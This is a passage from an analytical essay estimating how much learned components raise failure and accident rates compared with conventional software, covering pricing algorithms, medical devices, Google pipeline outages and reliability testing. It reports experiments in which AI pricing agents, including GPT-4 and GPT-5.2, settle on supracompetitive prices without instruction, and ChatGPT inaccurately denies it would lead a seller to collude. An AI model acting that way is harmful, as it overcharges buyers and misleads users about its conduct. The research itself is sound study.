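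profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

The sellers' profit gain is 0 per cent under competition and 100 per cent under monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, it was between 70 and 90 per cent. With the main settings, it was 85 per cent for two sellers, 64 per cent for three and 56 per cent for four.

Calvano and colleagues tested whether profits were high only because the programs had failed to learn that a lower price would earn more. When they removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to a price cut, the profit gain almost disappeared. It also fell to 16 per cent when they set δ to 0.35, which made future profits count for little, and up to 12 percentage points of that gain could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. With memory and a high δ, the programs responded to a price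 cut by lowering their own prices for a while and then gradually returning to the old level.

*Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) repeats the experiment and casts some doubt on calling this a punishment. When the researchers forced one program to raise its price for a round, the other lowered its price, although it would have sold more by leaving its price alone. The researchers suggest the programs may just be returning to their usual price after any disturbance. Buyers pay too much in either case, but the explanation matters for predicting whether high prices would last against a different rival.

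Learning also doesn't always lead to high prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites earlier work which found that whether prices end up competitive can depend on how the algorithm learns, particularly whether it accounts for what it would have earned at other prices. A Q-learning program doesn't, because it updates only the cell for the price it charged.

### Do the programs need too long to learn?

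Calvano and colleagues' programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle when their settings were in the middle of the range tested. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour on average. At that rate, 850,000 rounds would take 97 years. Most shops can't make a round much shorter, because customers need time to react before the program can learn from its profit.

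In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel conclude that Q-learning can learn to collude, but too slowly to matter to a real firm. They also object that the simulations make both competitors start using the same algorithm, with the same settings, at the same time, even though the first alternative pricing rule does better. They argue that two firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to coordinate their software that closely.

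Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this. They point out that profits begin to rise long before the programs settle, and that a firm could train its program on a simulated market first. To test the second idea, they gave each trained program a new partner. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old partner. The gain then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. The recovery still took tens of thousands of rounds, which would be several years at one round an hour. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), which found similarly high collusion in training, also argues for separating training from testing.

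Better algorithms have shortened the learning time. Frick used soft actor-critic, a method that replaces the table with neural networks, so that one observation also changes the estimates for nearby prices. The programs could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, but at one round an hour that is about six years, which is still a long time to run a pricing program that hasn't finished learning. In 36 per cent of Frick's tests, a seller that cut its price for one round would have lost money. In the rest, cutting the price typically raised profit by only a few hundredths of a per cent.

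Slow learning could also harm buyers. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) shows that in a class of simple markets, Q-learning programs without memory should eventually reach competitive prices if they explore enough. But when future profits count heavily, this takes so long that prices could stay high for longer than any real market would last.

### Language models that set prices

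Language models largely avoid the training problem, because their developers have already trained them on text. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them in the same simulated market. In each round, a model received the costs, up to 100 rounds of price and profit history, and notes it had written for itself in the previous round. The researchers instructed it to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or tell it that its competitor was also a program.

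Fish and colleagues ran each market for 300 rounds, which would take less than two weeks at one round an hour. With GPT-4, two slightly different prompts both led to prices above the competitive level. One repeated the instruction not to do anything that undermines profitability, and profits were close to the monopoly level. The other included a sentence saying that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and prices were lower than with the first. Models given the first prompt also gave this information when asked, so the added sentence probably lowered prices by drawing attention to undercutting.

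Their published averages make it possible to calculate the profit gain as Calvano and colleagues defined it:

| Model and prompt | Average profit | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 22.29 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that stresses profit | 27.19 | 43% |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting, with sooner profit preferred | 28.25 | 52% |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 28.62 | 55% |
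| Monopoly benchmark | 33.75 | 100% |

Economic theory predicts that sellers who care less about the future will compete harder. When the researchers told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profit, the profit gain barely changed, and references to price wars became more common in its notes. The problem persisted when Fish and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, a more capable model, in February 2026, although OpenAI has released newer models since.

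They also tested whether the notes affected the prices by going back to an early round, replacing a model's notes with a sentence, and running the round again. Prices rose substantially when the sentence was about avoiding price wars, even though it read like general business advice. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038 on average, compared with a monopoly markup of 0.92.

The objection about identical programs is harder to answer. When Fish and colleagues gave the two prompts to different sellers, both sellers charged more than the competitive price, but the one whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more. A firm that noticed this would have a reason to switch to that prompt, and its competitor might follow, which could gradually lower prices. The experiment could not show this because the prompts stayed fixed for all 300 rounds.

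### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied real sellers at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no list of the stations that used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software arrived. Stations that expected higher margins might have been keener to buy the software, so the researchers based their estimates on adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

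In Assad's earlier working paper, adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with exactly two stations, margins didn't change when one adopted the software and rose by 28 per cent when both did. This pattern is good evidence of an interaction. If the software had raised margins just by predicting demand better, a station on its own should have benefited too.

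A 28 per cent rise in the margin raises the price by a much smaller percentage. If a station makes 8 cents on a litre that sells for €1.40 (invented figures), the increase is a little over 2 cents, or 1.6 per cent of the price. A driver would hardly notice this among ordinary movements in petrol prices.

Frick writes that margins rose gradually over a couple of years, as one might expect if the programs were learning, but he adds that a study of collusion between people found a similar timescale. The researchers also inferred the use of software from prices, so they can't show that it was learning. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the study, write that pricing software has evolved from rule-based to AI-driven, and some stations may have had the older kind. The study also compares the software with whatever the stations used before, which may not have been a fixed-rule program. It supports the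 claim that pricing software can raise margins when competitors both use it, but it can't measure how much learning adds to the increase.

### Runaway prices and steady overcharging

The $23.7 million price of the book was easy to notice. In Fish and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79, which is 22 per cent above the competitive price of 1.47. A buyer would need to know the seller's costs and the demand for the product to tell that this price was too high. Perhaps learning replaces runaway pricing loops with steady overcharging that nobody notices.

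A plausible reason is that the booksellers' rules apparently responded only to each other's prices, not to whether anyone bought the book. A program that learns from its profits would earn nothing at $2 million and would lower its estimate for that price. However, these experiments could hardly have produced a runaway price, because Calvano and colleagues allowed only prices between about 1.43 and 1.97, and Fish and colleagues gave their models a text meant to deter them from exceeding a ceiling. Fixed rules can have a ceiling too, and many commercial repricing tools let sellers set one.

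Software can overcharge steadily or in cycles, whether or not it learns. In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, both learning programs settled on constant prices in 64 per cent of sessions, alternated between two sets of prices in 24 per cent, and followed longer cycles in 12 per cent. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) found that learning programs increasingly ended up in cycles at high prices as the number of available prices grew. These cycles resemble those that resetting rules produced on Amazon. Two fixed rules that match each other can also hold a high price indefinitely.

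The cause of high prices is harder to find when the pricing software has learned its strategy. A matching rule is one line on a dashboard. A Q-learning program's strategy is spread over 3,375 numbers, but Calvano and colleagues suggest that a competition authority could obtain the program and test it in a simulated version of the market. A language model's behavior is harder to trace, because its tendency to avoid price wars isn't written in the prompt, and nobody knows what in its training produced it. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it answered that it wouldn't, so a seller who relied on that answer could overcharge customers in good faith.

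That also affects what counts as an accident. A price rise is an interaction accident if a learned program causes it without being told to, but not if a designer writes a resetting rule, because the designer intends the price to rise. Learning could therefore increase the number of interaction accidents even if buyers paid the same as before.

### Cases where learning did less harm

Hillenbrand and colleagues ran the comparison that comes closest to holding everything else fixed. They had language models fill in the same dashboard as the human participants, for the same 50-round market. The finished programs were fixed rules in both cases, so only the designer changed. Models built to reason at length before answering produced substantially higher prices than people did, largely because they often chose tit-for-tat. Models not built to reason this way produced low prices because more of them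 chose to undercut.

So the answer differed between types of language model, even though the job and the market were the same. A study that tested only one type could have concluded that learning raises prices or that it lowers them. The comparison is still between language models and people as writers of the rules, not between ways of setting the price in each round.

Learning may also help some shoppers. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, studied programs that handle advertising as well as prices. In slides on the work, Zhao concludes that algorithmic pricing can benefit consumers who consider only a few products, and reports supporting evidence from Amazon. When shoppers compare more products, prices rise instead, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Like the petrol study,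 the Amazon evidence can't separate learned programs from fixed rules, because the researchers inferred the use of algorithms from how prices moved together.

Results from one market may not carry over to another. At a 2017 conference, researchers entered a wide variety of pricing and learning algorithms in a simulated market contest. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018) reports that none consistently did better than the market, and that their relative performance changed a lot between markets with two sellers and markets with more.

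None of these pricing studies has a clean case in which replacing a fixed rule with a learned program reduced failures or increased them. The experiments with learning mostly use the competitive price as their benchmark, and fixed rules don't reliably produce that price. If two learned programs have a profit gain of 85 per cent and the rules they replaced had one of 60 per cent (an invented figure), learning has added only 25 of the 85 points.

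### The same comparison for a medical device

Overcharging is a mild harm compared with a radiation overdose. Medical devices allow a similar comparison when a manufacturer adds a learned component to a device that hospitals already use. Surgeons do the same operations before and after the change, and regulators collect reports of injuries and malfunctions. The raw number of reports can be very misleading, though, as an invented surgical navigation system shows:

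| | Two years before the change | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Reports of a problem | 10 | 60 |
| Reports per 1,000 operations | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reports traced to the device | 4 | 12 |
| Traced reports per 1,000 operations | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Reports rose sixfold, but surgeons also used the system three times as often, so the number of reports per use only doubled. When investigators worked out which problems the device had caused, they found no increase.

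Real data could easily show the opposite. If investigators missed some of the learned component's silent failures, the figure in the last row would be too low after the change. A report shows only that somebody suspected the device or had to report an injury that happened while it was in use. If a surgeon damages an artery, the navigation system may have shown the wrong position, or the surgeon may have misjudged a correctly displayed position. To tell which, an investigator would need a record of what the screen showed and where the instrument was.

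Even a real rise in traced problems might not come from learning. The same update could have changed the sensors or the display, and surgeons might have started using the system for harder operations. The best check would be a comparison with hospitals that received the rest of the update without the learned component.

Recalls are a less direct measure than injuries. A manufacturer may recall a device because of a fault that hasn't hurt anyone, and one recall may cover a single machine or thousands. Recall counts for devices with learned components have to be compared with counts for devices of a similar age that do similar work. Hip implants, for example, can't have software bugs, so including them in the comparison group would make almost any program look bad.

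## How large is the increase likely to be, and could it be measured?

A rough estimate from Google's outage records is that a learned component raises a system's failure rate by about 40 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time gives estimates from about 20 to 100 per cent. These figures cover failures of every kind because nobody has the data to make the same estimate for interaction accidents alone. Measuring a 40 per cent increase would take about 250 failures, which is practical for minor failures but not for serious accidents.

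### An estimate from one pipeline

Suppose a system with a learned component has 100 failures over some amount of use, and a share *f* of them happened because of learning. If the others would have happened anyway, the baseline is 100 × (1 − *f*), so

ratio to the baseline = 1 / (1 − *f*).

Google classified 30 per cent of the outages in one of its pipelines as inherent to machine learning. Setting *f* to 0.30 gives 1 / 0.70, or 1.43. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement, because Google's records don't show which outages would have happened without the model.

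Chip Huyen's count for the same pipeline, 36 of 96 outages, gives a ratio of 1.60. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. If those 96 outages were a random sample of the outages such a pipeline produces, the true share could plausibly be between 28 and 47 per cent, and the ratio between 1.4 and 1.9.

The formula also assumes that every failure has been recorded, that the rest of the system would be the same without learning, and that nothing would replace the learned component. The table starts from Google's 30 per cent and changes one of these assumptions in each later row:

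| Assumption | Failures with learning | Failures without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 failures in 100 are due to learning | 100 | 70 | 1.43 |
| Conventional code doing the same job would add failures equal to 20% of the rest | 100 | 84 | 1.19 |
| Another 30 failures due to learning are silent and go unrecorded | 130 | 70 | 1.86 |
| Half of the 40% due to distributed systems exists only because learning needs that machinery | 100 | 50 | 2.00 |

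The 20 per cent, the 30 silent failures and the half are all invented.

The second row is closest to the comparison that matters, because the job usually has to be done. The increase could also be negative. If the conventional code added 30 failures instead of 14, the ratio would be 1, and if it added more than 30, the learned component would be safer. That outcome is easy to imagine for a job that explicit rules do badly, such as reading X-rays.

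The third row overstates the effect of learning by including every silent failure, since conventional programs also fail silently. If ten of the 30 silent failures would have happened anyway, the ratio falls from 1.86 to 1.63.

The idea behind the fourth row has some support. McGlohon calls Google's platform a "pipeline of pipelines", in which training systems sometimes depend on one another and may share data. Underwood says that once a model is stable, quality problems often come from things like stalled pipelines or a shortage of computing resources. A program of hand-written rules would need less of this machinery.

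However, the ratio is 2.00 only if the 30 per cent and the 40 per cent don't overlap, and Papasian and Underwood's categories allow them to. If all 30 machine-learning outages were also distributed, only ten other distributed outages would be left. Attributing half of those to learning gives a ratio of 100 / 65, or 1.54.

Applying all three adjustments to the original figures gives 130 failures with learning and 60 without, a ratio of 2.17. Leaving out the conventional replacement raises the ratio to 2.6.

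None of these ratios is specific to interactions. Suppose that 14 of the 70 failures in the baseline were interactions, which is the 20 per cent share that Tang and colleagues found among cloud outages. The ratio for interactions then depends on how many of the 30 failures due to learning were interactions too:

| Interactions among the 30 | Interactions with learning | Interactions without | Ratio |
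|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 20 | 14 | 1.43 |
| 15 | 29 | 14 | 2.07 |
| 30 | 44 | 14 | 3.14 |

So the same overall ratio of 1.43 could mean no increase in interaction failures or more than three times as many. Google's records don't show which row is right. The ways learned components could cause interactions make the first row unlikely, but we can't use them to choose among the other rows.

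All of this is also based on one company's pipeline, which continually retrained its models. A network with fixed weights inside an X-ray machine has no such pipeline, so its failures could be very different.

### More accidents from more use

The number of accidents depends on how much people use a component as well as on its accident rate. If a learned component has 1.4 times the baseline rate and people use it three times as much, the number of accidents is 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times as high.

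For example, suppose a conventional program has 10 accidents per million uses and people use it a million times a year. Its learned replacement has 14 accidents per million uses, and people use it three million times:

| | Uses per year | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 1 million | 10 |
| Conventional program, if people used it as much as the learned one | 3 million | 30 |
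| Learned component | 3 million | 42 |

Of the 32 extra accidents, 20 come from the extra use and 12 from the higher rate. A newspaper could truthfully report that accidents had quadrupled since the change, and most readers would conclude that the new component is four times as dangerous. Accidents can increase even if the learned component is safer per use. With 0.8 times the old accident rate and three times the use, there would be 24 accidents a year instead of 10.

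An engineer choosing between the two components for a fixed amount of work needs the ratio of accident rates, while a hospital planning how many emergencies to prepare for needs the total number of accidents. It is harder to say who should answer for the 20 accidents from extra use. If the learned component is so cheap or capable that people use it for work they previously left undone, then in a sense learning caused those accidents. But it also brought whatever good the two million extra uses did, and it would be unfair to count the accidents without the benefits, or the benefits without the accidents.

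### What failure-free testing can show

Testing a component can put an upper limit on its failure rate. If the rate is *p* per use, the chance of *n* uses without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So after *n* failure-free uses, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A thousand uses without a failure rule out rates above 3 in 1,000. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes three million uses with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

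Testing like this puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate of each component, but gives little evidence about which fails more often. If a conventional program and a learned one both get through 3,000 uses without a failure, both rates are probably below one in 1,000, but one could still be a hundred times the other.

For the most dangerous jobs, testing would take too long to establish even the limit. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A copy that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

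Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after a run without failures. For someone who starts with no opinion about the program, the probability that it runs for another *t* hours without failing, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing, and a 95 per cent chance of getting through the next 53. A tester who starts with a strong belief that the program is reliable can claim more, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief and not from the test.

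They point out that products with many copies in service can build up far more experience than any laboratory test. They also calculate that if aircraft just met a requirement of one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure over 30 years. That implies about 100 million hours of flying. By the rule of three, even if the fleet flew all those hours without a failure, this would show only that the rate is below 30 per billion hours, which is 30 times the required rate.

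Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, is more hopeful, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli also describe a favourable case, which is a system that receives few inputs in service but can process them quickly in a test. If each test takes a tenth of a second, then the expected time to the first failure, for the same one-in-a-billion requirement, is:

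| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |

Many learned components fit this description. A network that reads a few X-rays an hour in a clinic can read thousands an hour in a test. But Butler and Finelli note that somebody also has to determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program. A second program might be able to check a tax program's answers, but for the X-ray network, a radiologist has to look at the image or the clinic has to wait to learn whether the patient is ill.

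### Testing the parts doesn't test the interactions

Interactions need their own tests because the failure rates of individual parts don't show how often the parts fail together. In Butler and Finelli's example, three teams each write a version of the same program, and the system uses the output that the majority of versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. An engineer could then claim very high reliability after modest testing.

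However, the failures aren't independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too.

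Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli point out that if the true rate were once in ten million hours, a thousand times higher, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

The same difficulty applies when a learned component joins a larger system. Testing the network on a million pictures and the braking software on a million signals doesn't show how often the two together will cause a crash. Engineers have to run them together, and for a long time if harmful combinations are rare.

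The increase is harder to measure when learned components change often. Littlewood and Strigini note that running a program for a long time seems to be the only way to be confident that a fix has introduced no new fault. Strictly speaking, testing therefore has to start again each time a team retrains a model. The average pipeline at Google puts nearly two new versions into use each day, so each version would have an operating record of about half a day.

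For models that teams retrain regularly, Underwood suggests getting around this by predicting a model's reliability from the average of its previous runs. This tests the training process rather than the individual model. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for such cases. If a method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and the tester had no opinion beforehand, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 100 good versions in a row, the next one has a 99 per cent chance of being good, which may be enough for recommending films but not for controlling a radiation beam.

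The approach also assumes that the next version resembles the earlier ones. *Forecasting Extreme Production Outages in Agile, Big Data and Machine Learning Services* (2025) finds that traditional one-parameter reliability models are inadequate for modern services because engineers keep adding and removing defects. This problem affects conventional services that change daily as much as it affects learned ones.

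### How many failures a comparison needs

To compare two components, researchers need failures from both. Suppose each gets the same amount of use, and *r* is the true ratio of their failure rates. The number of failures to expect from the conventional component before the difference becomes clear is about

7.85 × (1 + *r*) / (*r* − 1)².

The learned component will have *r* times as many. The 7.85 comes from two common standards: 95 per cent confidence, which limits false alarms, and 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that is really there. Applied to the earlier ratios, the formula gives:

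| True ratio | Conventional failures needed | Learned failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 474 | 565 |
| 1.43 | 104 | 149 |
| 1.86 | 31 | 57 |
| 2.00 | 24 | 48 |

Detecting a 43% increase takes about 253 failures in all, while detecting a 19% increase takes more than a thousand. So if the true increase is small, researchers will probably miss it, and a finding of "no significant difference" after 20 or 30 failures is almost no evidence that there is no increase.

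These numbers are manageable for minor failures. A website whose search box fails once in a thousand searches needs about 104,000 searches with each version, which a busy site might handle in a day.

For serious accidents they are hopeless. The Therac-25 caused about one massive overdose for every three machine-years. At that rate, eleven machines would take 28 years to produce 104 overdoses, and nobody would let them run that long. (The same arithmetic applies to conventional software, so it is equally hard to prove that a learned component is *safer* by counting accidents.)

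The formula also treats failures as independent, but one faulty update can cause thousands of wrong answers. If failures always came in groups of five, researchers would need five times as many failures, because each group provides only about as much information as one independent failure. Such grouping matters more for a model that many products share.

Running both components on the same inputs reduces the amount of testing needed to detect an increase. Suppose the conventional component fails on 104 inputs and the learned one fails on 149, including 60 on which both fail. Those 60 cancel out, leaving 44 against 89. The difference is still 45, but it has less random variation, so it is 3.9 standard errors instead of 2.8.

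Companies often compare two components by letting one act while the other runs in the background. That works well for finding wrong answers but badly for finding interactions, because the background component's answers aren't used. Two pricing programs can't push each other's prices up if one of them never changes a price. To find interactions, a company would have to put both components into real use and assign requests, shops or hospitals to them at random. It could reasonably do this with search results, but a hospital would need good evidence of safety before it agreed.

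Comparing failures across companies is harder still, since they would have to agree on what to count and then report it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists among its main findings that definitions of AI incidents are inconsistent, that companies and regulators detect incidents too late, and that companies are hard to motivate to disclose them. If one company counts every wrong answer and another counts only outages, the first will look worse even if both use the same software.

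### The case for a small increase

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that companies and regulators can handle AI accidents much as they handle accidents with other technologies. It doesn't give a ratio for the increase, so we can only infer that it predicts a small one.

The size of the increase depends partly on how widely AI is used. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will keep spreading slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation. It cites a review of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the newest kinds of neural network.

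If they are right, the total number of accidents will rise slowly, whatever happens to the rate. In the earlier example, people used the learned component three times as much as the conventional one. If they had used it a tenth as much, it would have caused only 0.14 times as many accidents, even though its accident rate per use would still have been 1.4 times as high.

Their own example of why AI spreads slowly also shows that caution can fail. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis, so the tool had been learning partly from the doctors' conclusions. Hospitals were already using it when the problem was discovered.

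Another argument is that companies have good reasons to prevent accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor note that among four self-driving car companies, the safer ones have done better commercially. Waymo, which they describe as having a strong safety culture, has the best safety outcomes, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are too few to prove much, but the argument is sound where customers and regulators can see the failures.

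They accept that it works less well elsewhere. A crash is easy to blame on a car, whereas researchers still disagree about which harms social media causes. Many failures of learned components are more like the harms of social media. A buyer who unknowingly overpays because two pricing programs have settled on a high price won't switch to a safer shop. The ratio of 1.86 for silent failures therefore fits their argument worst, since people can't learn from failures they never discover.

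They also recommend ordinary safety engineering, such as systems that shut down safely and circuit breakers that stop an operation when it crosses a threshold. Like other checks, these measures would help conventional software too, so adding them wouldn't necessarily change the ratio.

### The case for a large increase

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, expects many uses of AI to be "even more susceptible" to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. That comparison doesn't show whether AI is more susceptible than conventional software, the baseline here, because a conventional trading program might also be more prone to interaction accidents than a nuclear plant.

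Some of his evidence applies to both kinds of software. He cites estimates that the software industry produces 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which is a reason to expect a high baseline. He also allows for exceptions where coupling is looser. For instance, when a court uses software to help sentence a defendant, people have to act on the result, which leaves some time to notice a mistake.

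His stronger argument concerns learning from near misses. Engineers often improve a system after an accident that almost happened, as they might after finding a blown fuse on a Therac-20. Maas says that with some AI systems it may be unclear what a near miss would even look like. This could make the increase grow over time. Suppose both kinds of software begin with 20 interaction accidents per million uses, and engineers remove half of the causes of conventional accidents each year but only a quarter of the causes of learned ones (invented figures):

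| Years in use | Conventional | Learned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 3.4 |

The learned component becomes safer every year, but the ratio still rises. A comparison in the first year would miss this entirely.

For a tenfold increase, learning would have to cause 90 per cent of all failures, because the first formula can be rearranged as *f* = 1 − 1/ratio. Google's figure of 30 per cent is far below that. Silent failures could make up the difference only if there were 600 of them for every 100 failures on record. That isn't impossible for a component that can repeatedly give wrong answers without an error message, but most of those answers would have to be serious enough to count as failures.

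*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about agents that act on their own. Incidents in 2026 involving such agents also reflect their autonomy, so they can't be counted here. But some of the paper's argument applies to components that only return an output. Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI systems to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace. Larger networks increase exposure and faster ones tighten coupling, so only the denser connections would clearly raise the accident rate with the job and coupling held constant.

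In one experiment, errors built up along a chain of rewrites. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5, an older model, then rewrote each article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. It got about 96 per cent right at first, and under 60 per cent after the eighth rewrite.

That is a loss of about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers with each rewrite. Some of the loss may be harmless, since a humorous version for teenagers can reasonably leave out a few details. The rewrites were also not compared with those of human writers, who would have lost some facts too.

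A long chain doesn't necessarily increase a learned component's losses relative to those of its alternative. Suppose the model loses 5.7 per cent of the remaining facts at each step and the alternative loses 4 per cent, a ratio of 1.43. After eight steps, the model has lost 37 per cent and the alternative 28 per cent, so the ratio has fallen to about 1.3. Hammond and colleagues are right that an error rate that is acceptable in one component can become unacceptable in a chain of eight, but this is equally true of chains with no learned components.
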